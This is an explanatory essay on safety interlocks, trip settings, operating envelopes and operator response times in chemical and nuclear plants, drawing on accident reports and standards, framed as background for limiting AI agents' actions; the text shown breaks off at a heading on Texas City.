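# Safety interlocks and operating envelopes in chemical and nuclear plants, and what they offer for limiting AI actions

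## Control systems, interlocks and operating envelopes

A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action unless set conditions hold, or shuts equipment down when those conditions fail. An operating envelope is the range of temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions within which a plant may run. Chemical and nuclear plants use the two together. Automatic controllers adjust the process without anyone's approval, and a separate safety system stops it if a measured variable crosses a limit that engineers chose beforehand. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, pose much the same problem of letting a machine act alone while people control how far it can go.

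### A vessel with a cooling jacket

Suppose that a stirred steel tank holds one liquid while a second liquid flows in slowly through a feed valve. The two react and give off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The operators want the contents at 80 °C. (The temperatures in this example are only illustrations.)

To keep a tank at 80 °C, a thermometer measures the temperature and a controller compares the reading with 80 °C, then opens the cooling-water valve a little if the tank is too hot or closes it a little if it is too cold. The cycle then repeats, and engineers call this a control loop. A large plant has hundreds of these loops, and together with the operators' screens and the automatic start-up and shutdown sequences they make up the control system. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, calls this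 the basic process control system. *Functional safety* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical reprint of the standard's first edition, defines it as any system that keeps the process running as desired but performs no graded safety function.

The loop can control the temperature only up to a point. The jacket removes heat at a rate of UA(T − T_w), where T is the temperature of the contents, T_w is the temperature of the water, and UA is a constant for the tank's wall and surface. This rate rises linearly with T, but the heat from the reaction climbs much faster, roughly doubling for every 10 °C by a common rule of thumb. With water at 20 °C, a rise from 80 °C to 90 °C increases the heat removed by a sixth and doubles the heat produced. The controller can make up the difference by opening the water valve further, but only until the valve is fully open. Past that point, each degree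 of warming brings on the next one faster, and the reaction runs away.

On 19 December 2007, a 2,450-gallon reactor making a petrol additive exploded in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people. A control program cooled the reactor by injecting water into its jacket according to how fast the temperature was rising, according to *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The investigators never found out which part had failed, but they concluded that lack of cooling was the only credible cause. They also concluded that the cooling system had no backup for any of several single faults: a supply valve stuck shut, a drain valve stuck open, loss of the compressed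 air that moved both valves, a blocked pipe, mineral scale, or a faulty temperature reading.

### Why the failed loop cannot rescue the plant

If the thermometer in the example sticks at 79 °C, the controller compares that reading with the 80 °C target and closes the water valve slightly, and the tank heats up. Adding an emergency rule to the same controller, such as "close the feed at 100 °C", would not help, because the rule would use the same stuck reading. A jammed water valve would also defeat the loop, because the controller can correct the temperature only by moving that valve.

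For this reason Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells companies estimating the risk of an accident to include control system failure among the causes, and not to count the control system as a protection. It also expects the control system to be independent enough of the safety system that one fault does not disable both.

A more recent accident involved no false reading of this sort. On 12 November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. Its vent valve normally held the pressure steady by letting out vapour, and the evaporating water carried away heat. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes how that valve stayed shut for about 18 minutes while the controller was commanding it to open fully. For the first eight of those minutes the temperature loop kept heating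 the tank with steam, because the contents had not yet reached their 300 °F (149 °C) set point. By the time they passed it, the pressure was almost three times its own set point. Cooling water then slowed the rise for a while but could not keep up with the reaction. The temperature loop worked as designed throughout, and its steam may have sped up the runaway.

### The safety instrumented system

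The remedy is a second set of equipment with a much narrower job, called a safety instrumented system (SIS). It consists of sensors, logic, and final elements, which are the valves or switches that physically act on the process. The example tank gets another thermometer, a dedicated logic unit, and a shut-off valve in the feed line. The logic unit has a single rule, which is to close the feed at 100 °C. This protective action is a safety function, and the automatic shutdown is called a trip. Nuclear reactor operators also call it a scram. The shut-off valve is added because HSE warns against assuming that a valve built for fine adjustment will also shut off a line properly.

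A demand occurs when the process reaches the trip setting and needs the safety function. Most safety functions in process plants face demands only rarely, once a year or less in the low-demand class that HSE describes. Harm then occurs only if something goes wrong in the process or its control system and the safety function also fails. But because demands are so rare, a failed safety function can go unnoticed for years.

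Designers reduce that danger by making the equipment trip when it loses power. In the example, compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, and an electric current keeps the air in. The logic unit supplies the current as long as the temperature stays below 100 °C. If the current stops, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve, whether the cause is a real trip, a cut cable, a blackout or a failed logic unit. The cooling-water valve's spring works the other way and opens it. Many power reactors apply the same principle, using electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core and drop them when the current fails. The drawback is an occasional spurious trip, which is a shutdown without a real hazard.

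Fail-safe devices can still fail, however. The Louisville vent valve was a fail-open valve, with springs that should have pushed it open when its air supply dropped. When CSB tested the matching valve from the neighbouring reactor, the springs worked. The investigators could not establish why the valve on the exploded reactor stayed shut, partly because they never recovered the device that regulated its air. They raise the possibility that this device trapped air inside the actuator, in which case the springs could not have opened the valve.

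A trip must also bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard has stopped developing. For the example tank, that means closing the feed and fully opening the cooling, which works only if most of the liquid already fed has reacted. In both accidents the dangerous ingredients were already in the vessel, so closing a feed valve would have achieved little. Such a process needs active measures, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, and these depend on power, water or stored gas being available during the emergency. HSE therefore treats those supplies as part of the safety system. The Jacksonville plant had a second source of water on site, but the operator had no immediate access to it. Nuclear plants always face this difficulty because the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat after a scram, so the safe state lasts only while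 cooling continues.

### The nested bands

Engineers place the control system, the operators and the SIS in sequence along the scale of each important variable. For the example tank the temperature scale might look like this:

| Temperature | Name | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 75–85 °C | Normal range | The control system adjusts the cooling water |
| 90 °C | Alarm | An operator looks for the fault and corrects it |
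| 100 °C | Trip setting | The SIS closes the feed and opens the cooling fully |
| 130 °C | Safety limit | None planned: damage or release may follow |

The gap between alarm and trip gives the operator a chance to save the batch and avoid a demand on the SIS. The gap between trip and safety limit allows for a thermometer reading that lags behind the liquid's temperature, a valve that takes seconds to close, and heat from material already in the tank. Engineers calculate the trip setting by working back from the safety limit to allow for these effects. Together, the bands for all the variables define the operating envelope.

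A vessel's pressure rating can be a poor guide to its safe operating limit, because the reaction inside may become uncontrollable well below that pressure. The Jacksonville reactor was rated for 600 psi and had a rupture disc, a metal membrane designed to burst and release pressure, that employees said was set at 400 psi. This seemed to leave a comfortable margin. But in laboratory tests for the CSB, a second, far more violent reaction occurred above 390 °F (199 °C), only 30 °F above the temperature at which the procedure called for cooling to begin. Once that reaction had started, a disc of any size set at 400 psi would probably have been useless, whereas one set at 75 psi would probably have vented the reactor in time.

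A plant can also have a written limit without a trip to enforce it. The Louisville plant had written limits of 355 °F and 75 psi for the reactor that exploded, with an instruction to evacuate if the pressure came near its limit and the reaction could not be controlled. According to CSB, neither limit had an alarm, and staff were still troubleshooting after both had been passed. The term "safe operating limit" can mislead, because the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, uses it for the value at which troubleshooting ends and a predetermined action begins. That definition fits the table's trip setting better than its safety limit.

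### Withholding permission and forcing a shutdown

The word "interlock" covers two actions. A permissive interlock prevents an action from starting until certain conditions are met, while a trip interrupts a process that is already under way. Engineers often use "interlock" only for the first, milder kind. On the example tank, a permissive interlock keeps the feed valve closed unless cooling water is flowing, the stirrer is turning and the contents are above 70 °C, whether the command to open it comes from an operator or the control system. The minimum temperature helps prevent overheating, because liquid fed into a cold tank would collect without reacting and then react all at once.

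Permissive interlocks and trips differ in how they reset. In HSE's account, permissive interlocks reset themselves, which is reasonable because the tank is ready for feed once the water flows again. Trips should not reset themselves without a specific justification. A self-resetting temperature trip would reopen the feed as soon as the tank had cooled to 99 °C, with the original fault still in place, and could keep reopening it until something else broke.

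How well either kind works depends on what it measures. HSE advises measuring cooling water flow, not just whether the pump has stopped, because a pump can run against a blocked pipe. It also prefers measuring a stirrer's torque to measuring its shaft speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still spins.

### Which standards apply where

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and other committees base their own standards on it. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The scope of the new edition includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, but the related requirements are limited to hazard and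 risk analysis and references to outside guidance (IEC, 2026).

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, to process plants. It was first published in 2003, and the current version is the second edition of 2016 with a 2017 amendment, which is still the version in the set of documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) lists the industries it covers as chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and non-nuclear power generation. Makers of new safety devices follow IEC 61508, while the companies that design and run the finished systems mostly follow IEC 61511. IEC 61511 provides a method for deciding how reliable each safety function must be, but people who know the plant make the decision.

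Nuclear power stations come under a separate standard for instrumentation and control, IEC 61513. Its third edition (IEC, 2026) aligned the text with the safety documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency. National law takes precedence over all of these standards, but it can leave gaps. The two main American regulations on chemical process safety apply to listed substances above threshold quantities, so neither covered the Louisville plant, which was heating sugar.

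### What people do and when

IEC 61511 arranges the work as a life cycle, and nearly all of it happens outside emergencies. People assess the hazards, decide which safety functions the plant needs, specify what each must do, and then design, install and check the equipment. Once the plant is running, they maintain and test the SIS and review any proposed change to it. Temporarily disabling part of it, known as a bypass, requires authorisation and a record. Operators stay at their screens to respond to alarms, and they can stop the process themselves, but the temperature trip on the example tank activates at 100 °C without anyone's approval.

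After a trip, people have to investigate the cause. HSE expects a protection system to indicate that a demand occurred and that the protective action took place, which gives them a starting point. The tank's feed should stay shut and its cooling fully open until someone has found out why it reached 100 °C.

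## How the limits are set and who may change them

The 100 °C trip setting on the example tank was an illustration. On a working plant, someone has to justify choosing 100 °C over 95 °C or 110 °C, and someone else will eventually want to change it.

### From hazard to number

Chemical companies commonly begin with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method that engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant drawings into short sections. For each section the team combines a variable, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Every combination that makes physical sense is a deviation, and the team works out what could cause it and what would happen next. A few entries for the example tank might look like this:

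| Deviation | Possible cause | Result | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling water flow | Blocked pipe | The reaction may run away | Lowest water flow at which feeding may start |
| More temperature | Thermometer stuck low | The reaction may run away | Highest temperature before the feed closes |
| Less temperature | Cooling valve stuck open | Feed collects unreacted, then reacts all at once | Lowest temperature for feeding |
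| More feed flow | Feed valve stuck open | The jacket cannot remove the heat | Highest feed rate |

A HAZOP identifies which variables need an upper limit, a lower limit or both, but it rarely supplies the numbers. Chemists get those by heating samples in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the heat a reaction gives off, and engineers put the results into a model of the full-size plant. For example, if the tests show that the tank's contents begin to decompose at 140 °C, a safety limit of 130 °C leaves a ten-degree margin for differences between a small sample and a full batch. The engineers then model the worst case they consider credible, such as a total loss of cooling when the tank holds the most unreacted feed. A trip setting of 100 °C is acceptable if the temperature then peaks at 124 °C, but if it peaks at 135 °C, they have to lower the setting or allow less feed into the tank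 at once.

All of this depends on the team having thought of the deviation, and a faulty specification can cause an accident even when the equipment works perfectly. The CSB found no evidence that the company in Jacksonville had carried out a HAZOP on its process. The investigators thought a thorough one would probably have led the company to test the reaction and discover how little its cooling and pressure relief could handle.

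### The chain of values at a reactor

In the United States, the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) prescribes how to derive a nuclear reactor's safety settings from its hazards. Every operating licence must include technical specifications, which are the plant's binding limits and conditions, and the company must derive them from the plant's safety analysis. That analysis models postulated accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe or a sudden withdrawal of control rods.

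The safety limit protects a physical barrier that holds back radioactivity, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, and three other values follow from it. For a variable that is dangerous when high, the analytical limit, at which the safety analysis assumes that the trip begins, is below the safety limit. The limiting safety system setting is lower again and is the least cautious trip setting that the licence allows. The rule requires it to be a value at which automatic protection will correct the situation before the variable passes the safety limit. The setting on the instrument itself is usually a little lower still, so that ordinary drift does not carry it past the licensed value.

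The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, which the technical specifications then set as a limit. In boiling-water reactors of this type, the figure is based on the strength of the steel. The vessel has a design pressure of 1,250 psi, and the engineering code for pressure vessels allows brief excursions to 110% of that, or 1,375 psi. The instruments measure steam pressure at the top of the vessel, but the bottom also bears the weight of the water, so a reading of 1,325 psi at the top corresponds to 1,375 psi at the lowest point.

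The analysis also has to assume starting conditions, such as full power and a certain coolant temperature. Its result holds only if the reactor is no hotter than assumed when the accident begins, so an operator who let the coolant run too hot could make the trip setting inadequate without changing it. The rule therefore requires a further kind of limit, called a limiting condition for operation, on any variable that serves as a starting condition in the analysis of an accident that threatens one of the barriers.

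The same rule is looser for plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel, which are chemical plants that handle radioactive material. A reactor's protective action must be automatic for any variable that has a safety limit, but a reprocessing plant's can be "either automatic or manual" (eCFR). A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down. A reprocessing plant may instead take the corrective action in its specifications, and it need not shut down if doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

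### Allowing for instrument error

A pressure gauge that reads 113 bar may be measuring a true pressure of 112 or 114 bar, so the trip setting has to lie some distance from the value used in the analysis. Suppose that a vessel has a safety limit of 120 bar, and that in the worst accident considered the pressure rises by 2 bar per second. The sensor, logic and valve together need 2 seconds to stop the rise. A trip that starts at a true pressure of 115 bar lets the pressure climb another 4 bar, to 119 bar, which is just acceptable. The analysis value is therefore 115 bar. (The process safety time, from the start of the deviation to the harm, sets an upper bound on any such delay.)

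Suppose also that the instrument has three sources of error: 1.0 bar from calibration, 0.8 bar from drift between calibrations, and 0.6 bar from changes in room temperature. Simply adding them gives 2.4 bar, which would be right if all three were at their worst, in the same direction, at the same moment. That will rarely happen if they are independent. Engineers instead square the errors, add the squares and take the square root:

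√(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = √2.00 ≈ 1.4 bar

For a variable that is dangerous when it rises, the highest permissible setting is the analysis value minus this combined error:

115 − 1.4 = 113.6 bar

The method works because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each of the three figures covers 95% of cases, the combined figure of 1.4 bar also covers 95%. In half of the remaining 5%, the reading is too high, which only makes the trip come early. In the other half, about one case in forty, the trip would start above 115 bar, and the conservative assumptions elsewhere in the analysis would have to compensate for the excess.

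The total depends on whether the errors are independent. If the drift in the example also came from the heat of the room, the 0.8 and 0.6 bar errors would rise and fall together, so engineers would add them directly to get 1.4 bar before combining them with the calibration error. The total would grow to about 1.7 bar, lowering the highest permissible setting to 113.3 bar. An error that always goes in the same direction counts in full. A gauge that always reads 0.5 bar low, for example, lowers the setting by 0.5 bar.

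For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, such as coolant flow, the setting must be above the analysis value to allow for error.

The setting must also stay clear of normal operation, which limits how cautious it can be. If the pressure in the example sometimes reaches 112 bar in normal operation, a setting of 113.6 bar leaves a margin of 1.6 bar. Adding the errors directly would have lowered the setting to 112.6 bar and the margin to 0.6 bar, probably causing more spurious trips.

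NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, from the technical specifications of an American pressurised-water reactor, contains the same calculation with real numbers. With all four coolant pumps running, the reactor trips when its instruments show 109% of full power. Because of calibration and measurement errors, the true power could by then be as high as 112%, the figure used in the safety analysis. The trip relies mainly on neutron measurements because some power surges happen too fast for pressure and temperature instruments to detect.

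### Limits at a chemical plant

American chemical plants have more freedom. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates those with large enough quantities of listed dangerous substances through its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. A company must record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. Its operating procedures must include those consequences and the steps for correcting or avoiding a deviation. The company must also analyze the plant's hazards, using HAZOP or another accepted method, and update the analysis at least every five years.

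OSHA lets the company set the limits and does not approve them before the plant starts up. Its rule also has no equivalent of the reactor chain, in which each safety limit on a variable has an automatic setting calculated to protect it. A chemical company may decide that an alarm and a trained operator are enough for a particular limit. Companies have this discretion partly because chemical processes differ far more from one another than power reactors do, and a regulator could hardly analyse each one. But the quality of a limit then depends heavily on the quality of the company's own hazard study.

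Some limits protect equipment from slow damage. If a furnace tube runs slightly too hot, its metal gradually stretches and its life shortens. A trip setting does little to prevent this, because the temperature may never come near it. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API RP 584, first published in 2014, addresses this with integrity operating windows, which are limits on variables that can damage equipment if they stay out of range for a given length of time.

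API RP 584 grades these windows by how soon someone must act. Crossing a critical limit calls for immediate action that engineers have planned in advance, because damage may follow quickly. If a variable crosses a standard limit, operators have a set time to bring it back. An informational limit mainly alerts specialists to a trend that may call for an inspection, such as slowly rising acidity in a water stream. For one furnace tube, a company might set a critical limit at a temperature where the metal could fail within hours, and a standard limit at a lower temperature where the tube would lose years of life.

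### Who may change a limit

A limit that suited a plant's original equipment may be too loose or needlessly tight for what replaces it. At a chemical plant under OSHA's rule, a change to a limit goes through management of change, the company's written procedure for reviewing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Only like-for-like replacements are exempt. Before making the change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any necessary changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also inform and train the people who run and maintain the process before the change takes effect.

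The procedure can be quick, and the people who know the process best take part in it. Its weak point is that the company authorising a looser limit also profits from the extra production. OSHA may examine the paperwork during an inspection or after an accident, but the company can make the change before then.

A reactor's technical specifications are part of its licence, so the operating company must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment to loosen them. Members of the public can ask for a hearing. For one batch of amendments announced on 23 June 2026, the deadline for requesting a hearing was 24 August, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks*, a summary from a service that tracks federal regulations.

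Such independence takes time and money, which gives companies a reason to keep the technical specifications short. The NRC training manual describes how plants have moved items that do not need this level of protection into other documents. These items include fire suppression systems and limits on how fast a reactor may heat up or cool down. Many plants keep a separate technical requirements manual, which they can change through a controlled process without an amendment. They may also revise the written reasons for a specification without an amendment, within the bounds of 10 CFR 50.59. That rule lets a plant make some changes, tests and experiments without asking the NRC first, but not change the technical specifications themselves.

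Moving a setting in the safe direction is much easier. Instrument staff can set a high-pressure trip below its licensed value without an amendment, provided they follow the plant's procedures. The pressurised-water reactor with the 109% trip also has a variable high-power trip, which, according to the NRC document, can be set no more than 10 percentage points above the power shown by the instruments. This setting comes down automatically when power falls, but an operator has to raise it by hand when power rises. If power rose from 50%, the reactor would therefore trip at 60% or below, instead of at the fixed limit of 109%, unless an operator had raised the setting.

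### Raising the power with a better flow meter

Loosening a limit can be legitimate, and the clearest case involves how plants measure reactor power. A plant calculates its heat output largely from how much water flows into the steam generators, or into the reactor vessel in a boiling-water design, and how much heat that water picks up. Most plants originally measured the flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the pressure drops as the water speeds up. To allow for measurement error, the NRC's rules required companies to analyse emergency cooling as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power.

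Ultrasonic meters, which time pulses of sound travelling through the water, can measure the flow more accurately. In 2000 the NRC changed the rule so that a plant could use a smaller allowance if it demonstrated a smaller error. For example, a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat might have an analysis that covers 3,060 megawatts. If a new meter brings the error in the power measurement down to 0.4%, the reactor can run at 3,060 ÷ 1.004, or about 3,048 megawatts, which is 1.6% more than before and still within the analysis.

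The NRC calls this a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate. An uprate is an increase in licensed power, and uprates of this kind are below 2%. The NRC also grants "stretch" uprates of up to 7%, which use margin already in the plant's design, and "extended" uprates of up to 20%, which usually need major changes to equipment such as turbines and pumps. All three require a licence amendment.

The rule's stated reason for the old 2% allowance was instrument error, so a plant that has reduced the error has a fair claim to the difference, even if using it removes some protection against mistakes elsewhere in the analysis. The plant does become more dependent on the meter. If the new instrument reads low by more than its stated error, the reactor will run above the power that its analysis covers, and everyone in the control room will see a normal reading.

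An uprate can also move other limits without anyone editing them. In the example above, a trip set at 109% of licensed power used to act at 3,270 megawatts, but after the uprate it would act at about 3,322 megawatts. The engineers must either show that the higher value is still safe or lower the percentage.

### The NRC's 2026 proposals

The NRC is revising most of its reactor regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. It has so far left the rule on technical specifications unchanged; the text in force on 9 July 2026 was last amended in December 2024. The NRC's main proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out in July 2026, and its list of major provisions includes no change to technical specifications.

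Several of those provisions would still affect the analysis from which the specifications come. New definitions and guidance would sort possible accidents by likelihood, which affects which ones a plant must analyse most strictly. Applicants could propose an alternative to the usual accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops from it. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that companies could also propose alternatives to existing acceptance criteria, many of which are fixed numerical limits on temperature, pressure or dose. A plant could therefore follow the same steps from safety limit to instrument setting and arrive at a different number.

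The proposal would also let plants make more changes without prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59. A company could use calculated risk figures, such as the yearly chance of core damage, to show that a change adds no more than a minimal risk. It could also switch to some new methods of analysis without a separate review of each, if it had an approved programme for checking its models. According to Power Magazine, the NRC argues that modern methods are more realistic than older ones and that the current rule can require a licence amendment merely because a company has adopted a better tool. That complaint is reasonable, but a more realistic model often shows more room below a safety limit than a deliberately pessimistic one, and under the proposal the NRC would review fewer of those models individually.

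A second proposal followed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists ten changes, ranging from earthquake design to control-room staffing, and none concerns technical specifications. Power Magazine reports that the NRC did ask for comments on technical specifications, among other topics, in a separate proposal on facilities that handle nuclear materials.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commission hoped to review a final version of the main reactor rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that, as of 28 October, the agency had only just completed its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order. That change lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

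### A unit on standby without limits

A limit is valid only for the mode of operation its designers analysed. The pressurised-water reactor described above has different high-power trip settings for different combinations of running pumps. ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had no such limits for the standby mode that one of its units was in when it exploded on 18 February 2015.

The unit was a fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products using a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off it. Slide valves in the connecting pipes, and the catalyst piled above them, normally keep the hydrocarbons and air apart.

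Two days before the explosion, vibration in a turbine forced the unit out of production and into a standby mode called Safe Park. The oil feed stopped, the slide valves closed, and steam flowed into the reactor to hold back hydrocarbons from the distillation column next to it. That works only while the pressure is higher in the reactor than in the column. *CSB Finds Poor Safety Caused ExxonMobil Blast* (Burridge, 2017) reports that the CSB found the unit was operating without pre-established safe operating limits and that the slide valve was significantly degraded. The catalyst had drained through the worn valve, leaving the steam as the only barrier.

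Escaping steam then hindered the workers trying to repair the turbine, and the refinery's staff reduced the flow. They had no set limit for how far they could safely reduce it. According to CSB's final report, managers had departed from the usual procedure for such a repair under a written permission from 2012, and had not adequately checked that the conditions of 2012 still applied. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the slide valve to the air side of the unit. They ignited in the electrostatic precipitator, a device that uses high voltage to remove dust from the exhaust gas.

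A large piece of debris narrowly missed a tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. According to Burridge, ExxonMobil replied that there was no evidence of any risk to the acid unit. CSB also found that the refinery had broken ExxonMobil's corporate safety standards several times before the explosion.

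## Why the trip does not wait for a person

An operator watching the example tank could close the feed valve, as the safety instrumented system does. Plants still use an automatic trip, partly because a person may take too long and partly because people make mistakes under pressure.

### The time budget

*Process Safety Time*, from the British equipment users' association EEMUA, gives the IEC 61508 definition of process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the harm that follows without a trip. That time has to cover the drift to the trip setting and the delays in the sensor, logic, valve and process.

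Suppose that the example tank loses all its cooling water while the feed keeps running. At 80 °C its contents warm by 1 °C per minute, and the rate doubles with every further 10 °C, as in the earlier rule of thumb for reaction heat. The time in minutes to reach a temperature T is then

t = (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−(T − 80)/10))

Suppose also that unreacted liquid can heat the tank by another 22 °C after the feed stops. To keep the tank below the 130 °C safety limit, the valve must close before it reaches 108 °C.

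| Time after cooling stops | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 min 13 s | 90 °C | Alarm setting |
| 10 min 49 s | 100 °C | Trip setting |
| 12 min 21 s | 108 °C | Last useful moment to close the feed |
| 13 min 59 s | 130 °C | Safety limit |

The process safety time is about 14 minutes, but only 189 seconds of it remain when the tank reaches 100 °C. The equipment must close the feed within the first 92 of those seconds, because closing it after the tank passes 108 °C is too late. If the thermometer lags by 20 seconds, the logic takes 1 second and the valve takes 4, the feed closes after 25 seconds, at about 102 °C, with 67 seconds to spare. The temperature then peaks at 124 °C.

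Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee and heads the consultancy Kenexis, argues that the standard's use of process safety time misleads designers because the count starts when a pump fails, perhaps minutes before any sensor could detect a problem. In January 2025 he said that the next edition would instead require designers to meet a "maximum equipment response time", counted from when the sensor reading reaches the trip setting. His rule of thumb for valves is one second per inch of diameter, so a 30-inch valve may need half a minute.

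In PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue*, Charlie Gould, an engineer at the contractor Fluor, describes a British refinery where sprayed water cools the steam entering older pipes designed for 280 °C. In a simulated total loss of spray water, the steam reached the trip setting after 3 minutes 47 seconds, and the pipe wall reached 280 °C after 5 minutes 6 seconds. That left 1 minute 19 seconds for the trip, which Gould estimated would need 15 to 60 seconds. A partial loss of spray water heated the pipe more slowly, so the designers added a second trip with a lower setting and a five-minute delay, which gives the control system a chance to recover and avoid a shutdown.

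A common rule of thumb is that the equipment should take no more than half the time available after the process reaches the trip setting. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for valves and sensors slowing as they foul or wear. Half is enough if the response time grows by about 7% a year for ten years. An electrical switch may need much less margin, and a valve in a dirty liquid might need more.

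### The same tank with an operator

Without the trip, the operator has to rely on the alarm at 90 °C, which sounds at 7 minutes 33 seconds with the same 20-second lag. The operator might take one minute to notice the alarm and find the right screen, four minutes to work out whether the thermometer, the valve or the water supply is at fault, and one minute to decide to abandon the batch. The feed valve would then close at 13 minutes 37 seconds, 76 seconds too late.

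An operator who finished the same steps in four and a half minutes would have saved the tank, so the result depends on who is on shift and what else is happening. An alarm at 86 °C would give the operator more than two extra minutes, enough even for the slower one. But the tank normally runs at up to 85 °C, so the alarm would often sound when nothing was wrong. The company could also tell operators to close the feed at once without looking for the cause. That would save most of the time, but the logic unit does the same thing faster.

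### What the rules leave to people

Since at least 1984, the American nuclear industry has had a standard for deciding which safety actions can be left to operators. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests that a design had to pass before its safety analysis could count on an operator to start or adjust a safety system. If an action failed the tests, the designers had to automate it or change the system. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), covers how a plant calculates, validates and tracks the time limit for each manual action.

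Elsewhere, automatic systems are usually expected to handle a fault without human help for about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, sets out this expectation and counts the time from when the control room receives an indication that the safety system is needed. If analysis shows that operators need 40 minutes to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, the plant must allow 40. The guide also cites International Atomic Energy Agency advice that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant.

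ONR acknowledges that its thirty-minute rule does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers provide automatic systems with enough capacity. It assumes that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. There are exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who is already controlling the load and only has to stop the crane may get credit for a much faster response.

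Process plants assume shorter response times but rely on the operator for only a limited reduction in risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company assume that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) also gives 10 as the typical limit unless a human reliability study supports more. According to the article, the usual response time is 10 to 15 minutes, so a hazard that develops in 10 seconds needs an automatic trip.

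Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give more detailed conditions in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that counts separately in a risk estimate.) They want more than 5 minutes between the alarm setting and the point of no return if the operator can respond from the control room, and more than 10 if someone must go out into the plant. They accept a one-in-ten chance of failure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can act alone and can see whether the action is working. The example tank allows about 5 minutes, which barely meets the control-room minimum and is far less than 15.

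Companies also have to show that their own staff can respond to the alarm. Bridges and colleagues call for training staff on every shift, including stand-ins, and for data from drills or another form of validation. They do not count an operator as protection against that same operator's mistake, because the fatigue or distraction that caused it may still be there when the alarm sounds.

### Human error rates

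Published error rates vary widely. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that in 1982 the agency used assumed failure rates for people and equipment to assess whether to require more automation at American reactors. Garry Moon, an HSE human factors inspector, lists "typical" failure probabilities in a set of slides.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reactor safety controls | 1 in 10,000 | NRC |
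| Trained reactor operator, later in an emergency | 1 in 1,000 | NRC |
| Trained reactor operator, early and under high stress | 1 in 100 | NRC |
| Choosing a switch among similar ones | 1 in 200 | Moon |
| Person under stress | 1 in 2 | Moon |
| Acting correctly after one minute in an emergency | 9 in 10 | Moon |

The NRC's figure for people under stress is fifty times better than the one in Moon's *HF in the Health and Safety Executive*. Part of the gap may come from training, since the NRC assumed practised operators, but neither document gives the data behind its number. The NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large and thought a more specific study could change the balance of costs and benefits by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement because it judged that simulators, training and better emergency procedures had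 dealt with the concern.

HSE declines to prescribe a figure for operators, and warns that methods for estimating human reliability need expert users and are open to user error. The tenfold credit is therefore best treated as a working convention. It is more cautious than the NRC's assumptions and more generous than Moon's figures for stress. Although the sources differ on the figures, they agree much better that people do worse when they have less time.

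### Texas City, 2005

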